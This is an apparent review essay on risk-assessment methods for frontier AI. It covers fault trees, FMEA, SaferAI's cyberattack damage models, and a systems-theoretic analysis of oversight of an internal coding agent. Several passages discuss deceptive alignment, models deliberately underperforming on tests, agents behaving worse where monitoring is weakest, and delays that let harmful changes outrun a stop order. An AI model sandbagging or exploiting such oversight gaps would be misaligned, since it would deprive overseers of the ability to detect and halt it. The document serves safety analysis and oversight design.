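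Gipiškis and colleagues also list red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, as a preventive barrier. It fits better among the activities that maintain the controls, because it doesn't block any requests and reduces the risk only if somebody fixes what the testers find. Touzet and colleagues include coordinated international shutdown protocols in their bow-tie for loss of control over a powerful AI agent. A company can't set up such protocols by itself, so a useful diagram would also mark which barriers exist and which are only proposals.

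### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA starts with the parts of a system. For each part, analysts list the ways it could fail, the causes and the effects. Many then score every failure for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. (Touzet and colleagues call the version with rankings failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, or FMECA.)

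Very different dangers can get the same number. The output filter, for example, can fail in two opposite ways:

| Failure of the filter | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses disguised attack code | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Blocks a security engineer's legitimate request | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |

The missed code could lead to a regional blackout, whereas the blocked request might delay an engineer by an hour. The scores are ordinal, as in a risk matrix, so their product has no clear meaning.

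The ranking can even lead a company to weaken a safeguard. Suppose engineers make the filter stricter, which lowers the occurrence score for missed code to 1 and raises the score for blocked requests to 8. The totals are now 27 for missed code and 72 for blocked requests. A team told to reduce the highest total would loosen the filter again. The company can avoid this by reviewing every failure above a certain severity, whatever its total.

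The detection score does improve on a matrix of severity and probability in one way, by ranking hidden failures higher. Touzet and colleagues apply FMECA to the training meant to align a model with its developer's wishes. They consider deceptive alignment, a failure that might arise if training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. They rate its occurrence as low but above zero, and its chance of detection as extremely low, so it ranks as highly critical. The occurrence rating is still a guess, and FMECA provides no way to improve it.

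### An early review for AI companies

Koessler and Schuett wrote their review for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They started from an international standard on risk assessment, added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and chose ten from more than 100. They recommended bow-ties, among other techniques, because they are simple and direct attention to controls. They advised companies to start with bow-ties and use the more laborious STPA for complex issues. They also warned that some bow-ties need strong protection because an attacker could use them to learn about a company's defences.

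Koessler and Schuett leave fault trees, event trees and FMEA off their list of techniques because they think these traditional tools for hardware reliability may be too simplistic for AI catastrophes, which involve economic and political interactions as well as technical ones. Including bow-ties is somewhat inconsistent with this, because a bow-tie contains a fault tree on its left and an event tree on its right. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge the overlap and say that bow-ties can also oversimplify.

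They also said that companies should reconsider hardware techniques if one AI system came to keep another in check. That has since happened. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical frontier company supervises its coding agents, including through automated monitoring and AI review of code. Testers can measure how often such a monitor misses something, much as engineers measure how often a valve sticks. The reason for leaving out fault trees is therefore weaker for these safeguards than it was in 2023, though it still holds for competition between companies or the erosion of public trust.

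Touzet and colleagues, who work mostly at SaferAI, are more favourable to the classical trees. They want analysts to lay out the causal steps with fault or event trees, then estimate the probabilities with methods that allow for dependence, such as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. In the utility scenario, analysts could use a network to assign the filter one miss rate for cases where refusal has failed and another for all other cases, and revise both after each round of tests. They would still have to know that the two safeguards are connected. Touzet and colleagues concede that the structure of the network is a strong assumption and difficult to validate.

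### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment combines such trees into an estimate for a whole plant or vehicle. American nuclear regulators adopted it reluctantly. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post on the history, experts recognised in 1966 that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers around it. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were possible but sufficiently improbable, which required numbers. When the main study began, one adviser wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study's report appeared in 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected it in 1979. But because the report's assumptions were explicit, critics could challenge particular data and modelling choices.

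Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, rebuild the method for general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers divide a power grid into generators and transformers. An AI system may also find ways to fail that its designers did not anticipate. Their assessors therefore work through four categories:

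- capabilities, such as planning a task with many stages;
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of industrial control software;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access;
- impact domains, where people, society or the natural world suffer the harm.

Assessors take one item at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else fixed and consider which new harms become possible. For example, a criminal group using an assistant that can only answer questions has to carry out an attack itself, but an assistant that can also run code and reach the internet might carry out some of the steps. Assessors using this method would re-examine the system because of the added permission, which a capability threshold would miss.

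Assessors must also consider what Wisakanto and colleagues call competence-based and incompetence-based hazards. An example of the first is the assistant writing effective attack code, and an example of the second is the assistant leaving a security flaw in an honest customer's program. The worst cases may combine the two, for example when a system plans well but misunderstands the side effects of its plan.

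The assessors then trace a path from the system to the harm and estimate its probability step by step. In the simplest version, they multiply the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does. Because the second and third probabilities are conditional, the method can account for the dependence that the 0.5% estimate left out. Assessors then place severity in one of six broad bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood in one of nine, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

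Bands suit the quality of the evidence, but they reintroduce some of the faults of a risk matrix. The tenfold error in the utility example would move the likelihood by about one level. The report card gives only the highest risk level in each group, so a severe scenario isn't hidden by averaging, but a model with one scenario at level 6 gets the same headline result as a model with 20. Examining more scenarios can raise the score but never lower it, so a company that wants a good result has a reason to stop early. Wisakanto and colleagues partly address both problems with a table that counts all the scenarios and a code that records how thorough the assessment was.

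### Use on real models

There seems to be no published fault tree, event tree, bow-tie, FMEA or full probabilistic assessment of a named frontier model. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a workbook, but describe it as an alpha version in initial user testing. Experts who reviewed their framework liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors, but their feedback doesn't show how risky any model is.

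Other researchers have applied these techniques to AI more generally. Touzet and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Barrett and Baum, which used fault trees to map how an artificial superintelligence might cause a catastrophe, without assigning probabilities. Koessler and Schuett mention two adaptations of FMEA to AI risks and a bow-tie diagram for the deployment of a harmful AI system. OpenAI's hazard table for Codex is a preliminary hazard analysis, a related but broader and less detailed technique that engineers use early in a design.

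Companies may draw such diagrams privately. Koessler and Schuett assumed in 2023 that some already used some of the techniques they reviewed. But without a published case, outsiders cannot tell whether a fault tree has ever led a company to delay a release or add a safeguard. The argument for these methods rests on their record in other industries and on worked examples.

### Accidents without a broken part

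Carlucci and colleagues considered all four techniques and set them aside. They argue that fault trees, event trees and bow-ties trace harm to the failure of individual parts and assume a clearly identifiable triggering event. They study loss of control inside an AI company, where staff might gradually lose the ability to check, reverse or halt what AI agents do to the company's code. This could happen even if every part works as designed, and without a clear starting point. They find FMEA less suited to such risks because it examines components one at a time.

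Some of this criticism applies to engineers' habits more than to the diagrams. The gates of a fault tree join statements that can be true or false, and these need not describe failures. "The model can write working attack code" belongs in the utility tree even though it describes a model performing very well. The stranded rental cars on the Washington ferries also fit an AND gate, with the ferry's movement and the anti-theft device as its inputs. But an analyst has to think of that combination before drawing the gate, and a fault tree offers little help with that. STPA is more likely to prompt the idea because it maps who controls what.

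The criticism about triggers applies most strongly to event trees, which cannot start without an initiating event. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the website for Wisakanto and colleagues' project, acknowledges that traditional probabilistic assessment often begins by assuming one. A fault tree needs only an end point, which can be a condition that developed slowly, such as "reviewers approve changes they have not read". But a fault tree is static, so it cannot represent a loop in which staff see few alarms, relax the checks and then see even fewer alarms.

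Slow changes of this kind can undermine several safeguards at once, a pattern Carlucci and colleagues call correlated control drift. Over months, a company grants exceptions to its access rules, removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leaves its review requirements unchanged while the volume of AI-written code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressure for productivity and all reduce control. The researchers derived the pattern from public documents and have not confirmed that it occurs in practice.

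A fault tree can show how much this drift matters, although it would not predict the drift. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, so all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. If work pressure raises each failure rate to 20%, the chance that all three fail rises to 0.8%. A manager responsible for one safeguard would see its failure rate double, but not the eightfold increase in the combined risk. If the same careless approval can defeat all three safeguards, the combined risk is higher still. The company would notice the increase only if it measured the failure rates again and updated the tree.

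The best reply to Carlucci and colleagues is to check each cut set for a common cause, a single condition that would bring about all its events. In the utility scenario, the refusal training and the filter may have learned from the same examples of harmful requests, in which case an unfamiliar disguise would defeat both. The company could train the filter on different examples, or add a safeguard that monitors something else, such as the account's behaviour. An STPA study might reach the same conclusion, but the cut set leads to it quickly, and multiplying the probabilities of its events shows how much making the safeguards independent would reduce the risk.

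The diagrams can expose missing barriers in the same way. In the event tree, the AI company had a 40% chance of warning the utility in time. If nobody at the company is responsible for giving that warning, the chance is zero, and the probability of a long blackout rises from 3.6% to 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. A capability test would not reveal this gap, and the event tree reveals it only if the analyst checks who would give the warning. The numbers should therefore come from people who know how the organisation works.

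Carlucci and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet put useful numbers on loss of control. Loss of control has no agreed breakdown into steps and no catastrophic precedent, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature. Analysts can still draw a fault tree without probabilities, as Barrett and Baum did, and use it to look for single points of failure. Quantitative work on cyberattacks is more promising because security specialists have a standard catalogue of attackers' methods and decades of records. SaferAI has supplemented these with experts' estimates in its risk models.

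## SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI's risk models estimate how much damage a certain kind of cyberattack does in a year, and how much more it would do if the attackers had an AI model of a given ability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), by many of the same researchers, then applies it to nine kinds of attack. The calculation combines AI models' scores on hacking tests with facts about criminals, victims and defences.

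### The damage formula

The method rests on one formula:

Expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

AI can raise any of the four factors. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in an attacker's success, speed or scale from using AI.

In a hypothetical example, 100 fraudsters each try to trick 10 companies a year into paying false invoices. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the victim $50,000. With AI, more people commit this fraud, and each makes more attempts and succeeds more often.

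| Factor | Without AI | Multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 100 | 1.2 | 120 |
| Attempts per fraudster | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | 1 | $50,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $1 million | 2.7 | $2.7 million |

No factor has risen by more than half, but the damage has nearly tripled. The formula can also be used to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the damage. If banks introduce checks that bring the chance of success back to 2%, the damage falls to 120 × 15 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $1.8 million. Murray and colleagues object that a company relying on capability thresholds does not know how much risk its safeguards remove.

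### The six steps

The modellers first choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They rank attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. The categories in Murray and colleagues' methodology paper allow 560 combinations. The researchers favoured attacks that are already common, dropped unrealistic ones and looked for cases in which AI would help. They ended up with nine: invoice fraud, theft of data for extortion, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small companies, ransomware against large companies, sabotage of small infrastructure, sabotage of large infrastructure, and espionage by a state. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

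In the second step, they build a risk model for each scenario from the four factors, and divide the probability of success into stages. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the modellers estimate each stage's probability assuming the previous stage has succeeded, then multiply the probabilities. Small improvements across the stages therefore compound. If an attack has seven stages that each succeed 70% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises each stage's probability to 80%, the attack succeeds about 21% of the time.

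The third step is to estimate the baseline, meaning the risk when attackers have no useful AI. For ransomware against small companies, Murray and colleagues estimated that 10 groups each make 200 attacks a year, that 6.4% succeed, and that each success costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than ransom. These figures imply losses of about $102 million a year. As a check, they scaled up the groups' ransom income to the whole ransomware trade and got about $600 million a year, roughly in line with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they also falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

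Fourth, the modellers choose key risk indicators, which are measurements that give indirect evidence about a factor. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The modellers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, which for Cybench they measured by how long the fastest human team took.

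In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmarks to the factors. The modellers show them a task and ask what value a factor would take if this were the hardest task that the attackers' AI model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group and then answer again. This procedure is a form of expert elicitation, which American nuclear regulators also use to collect judgements in a structured way when data are scarce.

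Finally, the modellers fit a distribution to each expert's answers to describe how likely each possible value is. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values and repeats the process many thousands of times. If 10% of the results exceed $1 billion, the estimated chance that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion is 10%.

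Suppose the multipliers in the fraud example range from 1 to 1.5 for fraudsters, 1 to 3 for attempts, and 1 to 2 for success. The annual damage could then range from $1 million to $9 million. It reaches $9 million only if all three multipliers are at their highest, and the simulation shows how rarely that happens.

### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI had first tried a smaller version. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts about a single stage of an attack, the development and deployment of malicious software. Given a baseline chance of success of 25%, the experts estimated 30–35% with the AI models of early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood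 what they were estimating.

For the larger study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine considered only ransomware against small companies, because even that was a lot of work. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, justify all 50 estimates, and revise them after the discussion.

The researchers therefore used simulated experts for all nine scenarios. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, descriptions of five imaginary security specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. For eight of the nine scenarios, all the uplift estimates come from this procedure.

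In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts' and never more than 15% away. But their estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of the human figure. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

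It is unclear whether the human or the simulated experts were more accurate. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI model that could solve a harder task, although the instructions stated that this model could also solve all the easier ones. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI models to estimate the danger of AI models is somewhat circular, especially once the models can recognise an assessment and bias their answers.

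The human experts raised facts about criminal organisations that a hacking test would not reveal. Some argued that the main obstacle to entering the ransomware trade is not technical. Newcomers usually work as affiliates of an established gang, which may demand a deposit, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a known name. Others replied that people could work without a gang, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. They also disagreed about whether groups would want to attack more often, since this attracts the police. If non-technical barriers and fear of the police do limit attacks, a large improvement in AI hacking skill might produce only a modest rise in damage.

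### What the estimates showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI models of October 2025 than without AI. Invoice fraud had the largest relative increase. Among other reasons, the simulated experts cited AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. Expected damage was even higher with a hypothetical AI model that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks.

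The simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against small companies illustrate the uncertainty. Each cell shows the most likely value, followed by the 5th–95th percentile range where available.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% (50 to 80%) | 70% (45 to 86%) | 71% (46 to 89%) |
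| Chance of locking the files | 80% (60 to 90%) | 82% (69 to 93%) | 84% (69 to 95%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |

The ranges overlap almost completely. The high estimate for the number of groups using the AI available in October 2025 is about 15 times the low estimate, but AI raises the most likely number by only a fifth. On these figures, a company would learn more about total damage from a better count of ransomware groups than from a more precise hacking test.

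To find out what drove the changes, Murray and colleagues divided each scenario's overall multiplier among the factors, using logarithms so that the shares add up. In the fraud example, the extra fraudsters account for 18% of the increase, and the extra attempts and the better success rate account for 41% each. No single factor was the main driver across all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would increase the risk of detection. Among the stages of an attack, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final disruption.

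AI also did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse. The researchers included small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move on to better-defended victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, where more groups attacked small companies but the number that attacked large ones hardly changed. The results for infrastructure were mixed.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell with the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. The modellers used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. For example, baseline damage values of $0.1 million, $1 million and $7 million give a mean of $1.85 million. If a simulated expert raises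 the most likely value to $1.1 million but narrows the range to between $0.8 million and $1.4 million, the mean falls to $1.1 million. The most likely damage has risen by 10%, but the expected damage has fallen by about 40%. Someone who saw only the expected damage might conclude that AI had made attackers less dangerous.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They do not report that any company has delayed a release or added a safeguard because of the results.

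### Missing safeguards and imperfect tests

An AI company would struggle to base a release decision on these risk models because the researchers assume that attackers have full use of the AI model's dangerous capabilities. They left out the company's own safeguards, reasoning that determined users can still get around most of them. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. In the fraud example, AI adds $1.7 million of damage a year. If the fraudsters have only a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards, the expected added damage is $0.51 million a year. The company could then compare the cost of better safeguards with the damage they would prevent.

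The risk models also leave out how defenders would respond. Companies might use AI to patch their software sooner, and the police might shut down a gang. Murray and colleagues justify the omission by saying attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true at first, but it is less convincing over several years.

The use of benchmark scores is another weakness, because the method wrongly assumes that an AI model can solve every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. One OpenAI model had solved five of the 47 BountyBench tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. They added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing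 harder. The model had failed 12 of those 14 tasks and solved three that were much harder.

Some factors have no suitable benchmark. Lacking a better option, the researchers linked Cybench to the chance that a victim pays a ransom, because the benchmark includes tasks on encryption. Several of the human experts doubted that skill at these tasks would indicate much about skill at negotiation.

Benchmarks also become less useful once AI models can solve every task, because the risk model then gives the same damage estimate for all of them, however much they differ. This problem is pressing because the strongest models have improved greatly since October 2025. The estimates for "current" AI are therefore out of date, and those for a model that solves the hardest tasks may already fit today's models better. The 22 experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues also worried about this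 saturation, and about AI models that recognise when they are being tested. They wanted tests designed for specific scenarios, and welcomed a move towards open-ended tests in more realistic settings.

If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on the test will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this error could matter more than any other in the calculation.

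### Factors that rise together

Multiplying averages can be misleading when the same cause affects several factors. Suppose there is an even chance that AI doubles all four factors or changes none of them. Damage then has a 1 in 2 chance of rising to 16 times the baseline, and expected damage is 8.5 times the baseline. An analyst who treats the factors as independent would multiply the average increase for each factor, 1.5, and calculate expected damage of 1.5⁴, or about 5 times the baseline, with only a 1 in 16 chance of damage reaching 16 times the baseline.

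Such links are likely in practice. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at hiding it, and a higher success rate should attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues accounted for some of these links by taking all the factors in each draw from the same expert, so if an expert expects AI to help attackers in every way, all the factors in that draw reflect this view. But they did not estimate how the number of attackers depends on the chance of success.

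Modelling every link would be laborious because five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Each link also needs an estimate, which may be too uncertain to improve the result. Some workshop participants doubted that the available data could justify more complex risk models.

In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and four co-authors proposed using a Bayesian network to represent the wider causes of AI-enabled cyber threats, including the strength of defences, and to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a preset limit. Crossing it could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. SaferAI already uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to follow an attacker through the stages of one scenario. A regulator could find the newer model more useful than SaferAI's nine separate damage estimates, because SaferAI's scenarios cover only part of cybercrime and the sum of the estimates would probably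 be too low.

The proposal also has problems. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show how defenders respond to attackers and how attackers then change their methods. It can also become unmanageably large. If an event has ten possible causes, each either present or absent, the modellers need the event's probability for each of the 1,024 combinations. They would have to get most of these numbers from experts, as SaferAI did.

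Workshop participants largely agreed that the field should use several risk models instead of looking for one best version. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but both predict that faster software repairs would prevent more of it than stricter account checks, which is enough to decide what to do first. A company that wants to show it is below a legal limit also has to defend the estimate itself. Jackson and colleagues include people who developed both of these methods, so they are not neutral judges, but they still describe validation as one of the least developed parts of the field.

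### What real data could test

Data on real attacks could show whether the estimates are roughly right. Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the recorded damage does not change, someone should review the model's assumptions. They make one testable prediction, which is that once AI models can solve the hardest BountyBench tasks, ransomware groups will carry out many more attacks in which they both steal and lock a victim's data. They expect firms that track cybercrime to notice the increase.

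Figures on software flaws are easier to find but are a poor substitute. Suppose the number of flaws recorded in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, while the share that attackers exploit stays at 1%.

The number of exploited flaws has doubled from 500 to 1,000, even though the percentage is steady. This does not show that damage has doubled, because criminals might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. Defenders also look for flaws in order to repair them, so a rise in the number recorded could leave attackers with fewer ways in. And attackers may not yet have had time to exploit flaws that became known late in the year.

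To test SaferAI's formula, researchers would need to know how many groups are active, how often they attack, how often they succeed and what each success costs. Victims often keep attacks secret, and attackers rarely publicise their failures. Even with good records, researchers would struggle to tell how much of a change in these figures was due to AI, because defences, police work and AI models all change at the same time. Databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part, though AI companies' reports of misuse might provide some of this information. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to tell what they would have done without it.

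Controlled experiments avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers can give two groups the same task, let only one use AI, and compare the results. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such studies begin, so that they cannot adjust their risk model to fit the results. A study of novices could test the estimate for one stage of an attack, but not for the whole attack. Researchers also cannot recruit a state intelligence agency for a realistic trial.

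### Why loss of control is harder to model

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also work for AI-assisted weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, though they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control fits the method least well of these risks. They don't claim it could work for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

One obstacle to applying this method to loss of control is that it needs a baseline above zero. For ransomware, the researchers can estimate how much there would be without AI, and then how much AI increases it. Without AI, nobody could lose control of an AI system, so the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues met the same problem on a smaller scale with kinds of cyberattack that do not yet happen. For loss of control, the experts would have to estimate the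 frequency directly, without past cases to start from.

They would also lack an agreed list of stages because, as Jackson and colleagues note, loss of control has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK. It's also unclear what would count as an attempt, since an AI agent that works all day inside a company doesn't launch separate attacks the way a criminal group does.

A company could still use part of the formula for a narrower danger. Suppose its AI agents carry out 1 million tasks a year and attempt something their instructions forbid in 1 in 100,000 of them. If the company's monitoring misses 10% of these attempts, about one a year goes unnoticed. The company could count the tasks and estimate the other two numbers through testing. But an agent that can tell when it is being tested might break the rules more often in real work, and where monitoring is weakest, so both estimates could be too low.

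The damage from that one unnoticed attempt is the hardest factor to estimate. The attempt might do no harm, or it might be the first step towards an agent that nobody can shut down. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss would mean an expected damage of $1 billion, while a 1 in 10 million chance would mean $1 million. SaferAI's experts had years of ransom payments and recovery bills to guide their estimates, but no comparable record exists for choosing between these two probabilities.

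## System-theoretic analysis of a coding agent inside an AI company

Even without knowing how likely loss of control is, analysts can examine who inside a company would notice that an AI agent was doing harm, and whether those people could stop it. Carlucci and colleagues do this for a coding agent that an AI company's own staff use to write and change software. They start from the threat that people can no longer undo or stop the agent's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a company that could stop the agent only a day after the damage was done would have lost control of it.

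The analysis lists six losses and focuses on two: the loss of proprietary information, and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. It excludes harm to society because that happens in a larger system that the company does not run, although such harm could begin with a theft from the company.

The typical company they reconstructed has substantial safeguards. Automated monitors read the agent's work, a second program discards most of the alerts and summarises the rest, and a small team examines a few of those in depth. Staff normally review code before it enters the shared codebase, and at least some agents run with restricted access to tools and networks. The researchers applied three methods, STECA, STPA and FRAM, to find out what could still go wrong.

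### Safety as a problem of control

STECA and STPA are based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s. In STAMP, an accident happens because no person or mechanism kept the system within safe limits, whether or not a part broke. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, explain that a controller needs a goal, a model of the system, feedback, and a way to act.

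A controller with a wrong model can cause an accident by doing what its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that slowed its descent with engines and had to shut them down on landing. Engineers expected the sensors in its legs to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software treated these false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

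Inside an AI company, a controller can be a manager, an engineer or an automated filter. The coding agent is both a controller and a controlled process, because it controls changes to the code while engineers control it.

### Who has the authority to decide

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), set out in Fleming's 2015 MIT thesis, is for the stage when engineers have only a written description of how a system will operate. For each decision, the analyst records who makes it, what it affects and what feedback that person receives. The analyst then looks for missing entries, unassigned safety duties, and controllers whose decisions could conflict.

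AI companies do not publish this kind of description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one using companies' safety frameworks and risk reports, and American and European law. Where these sources did not name a decision-maker or a source of feedback, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing. They then compared the resulting requirements with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as met, violated or unknown.

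The result was a table of 21 control relationships with about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The sources describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, and most of the doubts there concern whether a control is fast or thorough enough. They are much vaguer about who sets policy. Four actions have no named owner:

- keeping the rules on the agent's access to sensitive resources up to date as that access grows;
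- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting use of the model when confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the risk summaries and incident reports, so outsiders might expect to be able to check who is responsible for them.

The researchers also found that the sources name an executive safety officer who can let staff use a new model temporarily before a full audit is complete, but nobody with matching authority to cut back its use. The gap is somewhat narrower than this suggests, because in the researchers' table, the officer can also "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making general decisions about scaling. But the sources don't specify who can pull back a model already in use when doubts arise, which is the power that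 matters most in an emergency. They also don't specify what feedback the officer receives after either kind of decision, so an officer could approve early access and have no assured way of learning within days that it was a mistake.

Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have such owners without having disclosed them. Capability tests would not have revealed these gaps, but a company could easily close many of them by publishing a job title and a reporting line, and a regulator could ask for both without seeing any confidential code.

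### A stop order that comes too late

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) examines in more detail how decisions could fail. The analyst lists losses and hazards, maps who controls what, and then identifies unsafe control actions, which are decisions or commands that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances. Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen.

Carlucci and colleagues identify eight hazards. In one of them, the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. Their control structure has a safety and security team at the top, then the software engineer, then the agent, with the company's codebase at the bottom. One action available to the safety team is to shut down the agent. STPA gives the analyst four ways in which such an order could be unsafe, illustrated here with invented examples:

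| Problem with the order | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent goes on making harmful changes |
| Somebody gives it needlessly | An urgent security repair stops halfway |
| It comes at the wrong time | The harmful changes are already live |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff restart the agent before they find the cause |

The researchers list several reasons the order might come too late without any part of the system failing. The team may recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the alert may sit in a queue. Staff may hesitate because they would lose something by stopping the agent, or assume that another team is dealing with the problem. They may also have seen so many harmless alerts that they no longer react to a real one.

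The researchers used an AI model to generate about 250 such scenarios, checked them, and had a second copy of the model group them into around 30 types. They warn that using a model this way can skew which scenarios analysts consider, and they describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

A hypothetical case shows how delay can defeat a working safeguard. A company lets its agent change certain settings without prior review. At 9:00 the agent makes a change that exposes confidential files, and the change takes effect five minutes later. The monitor correctly flags the change at 9:00, but the alert takes 30 minutes to reach the safety team, which needs another 15 to get approval to stop the agent. The team stops the agent at 9:45, after the files have been exposed for 40 minutes. If the agent makes a change every five minutes, eight more changes have taken effect by then.

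A more accurate monitor would not help, because this one made no mistake. Even if the team could act without approval, the order would still come 25 minutes after the change took effect. The company has to shorten the whole process to less than five minutes or hold the change until someone has reviewed it. Carlucci and colleagues derive the same requirement from their hazard: oversight must be faster than any action that affects safety, and when it is not, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output.

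Holding every change for 45 minutes would delay a lot of work. If the agent makes 200 changes a day and only ten affect access rights or monitoring, the company could hold those ten and let the others through. A threat model describes which changes could lead to severe harm, so the company can use it to choose the ten.

### Google's trial of STPA

The best evidence that STPA finds real faults comes from ordinary software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot by Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects and judged that an analysis done at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

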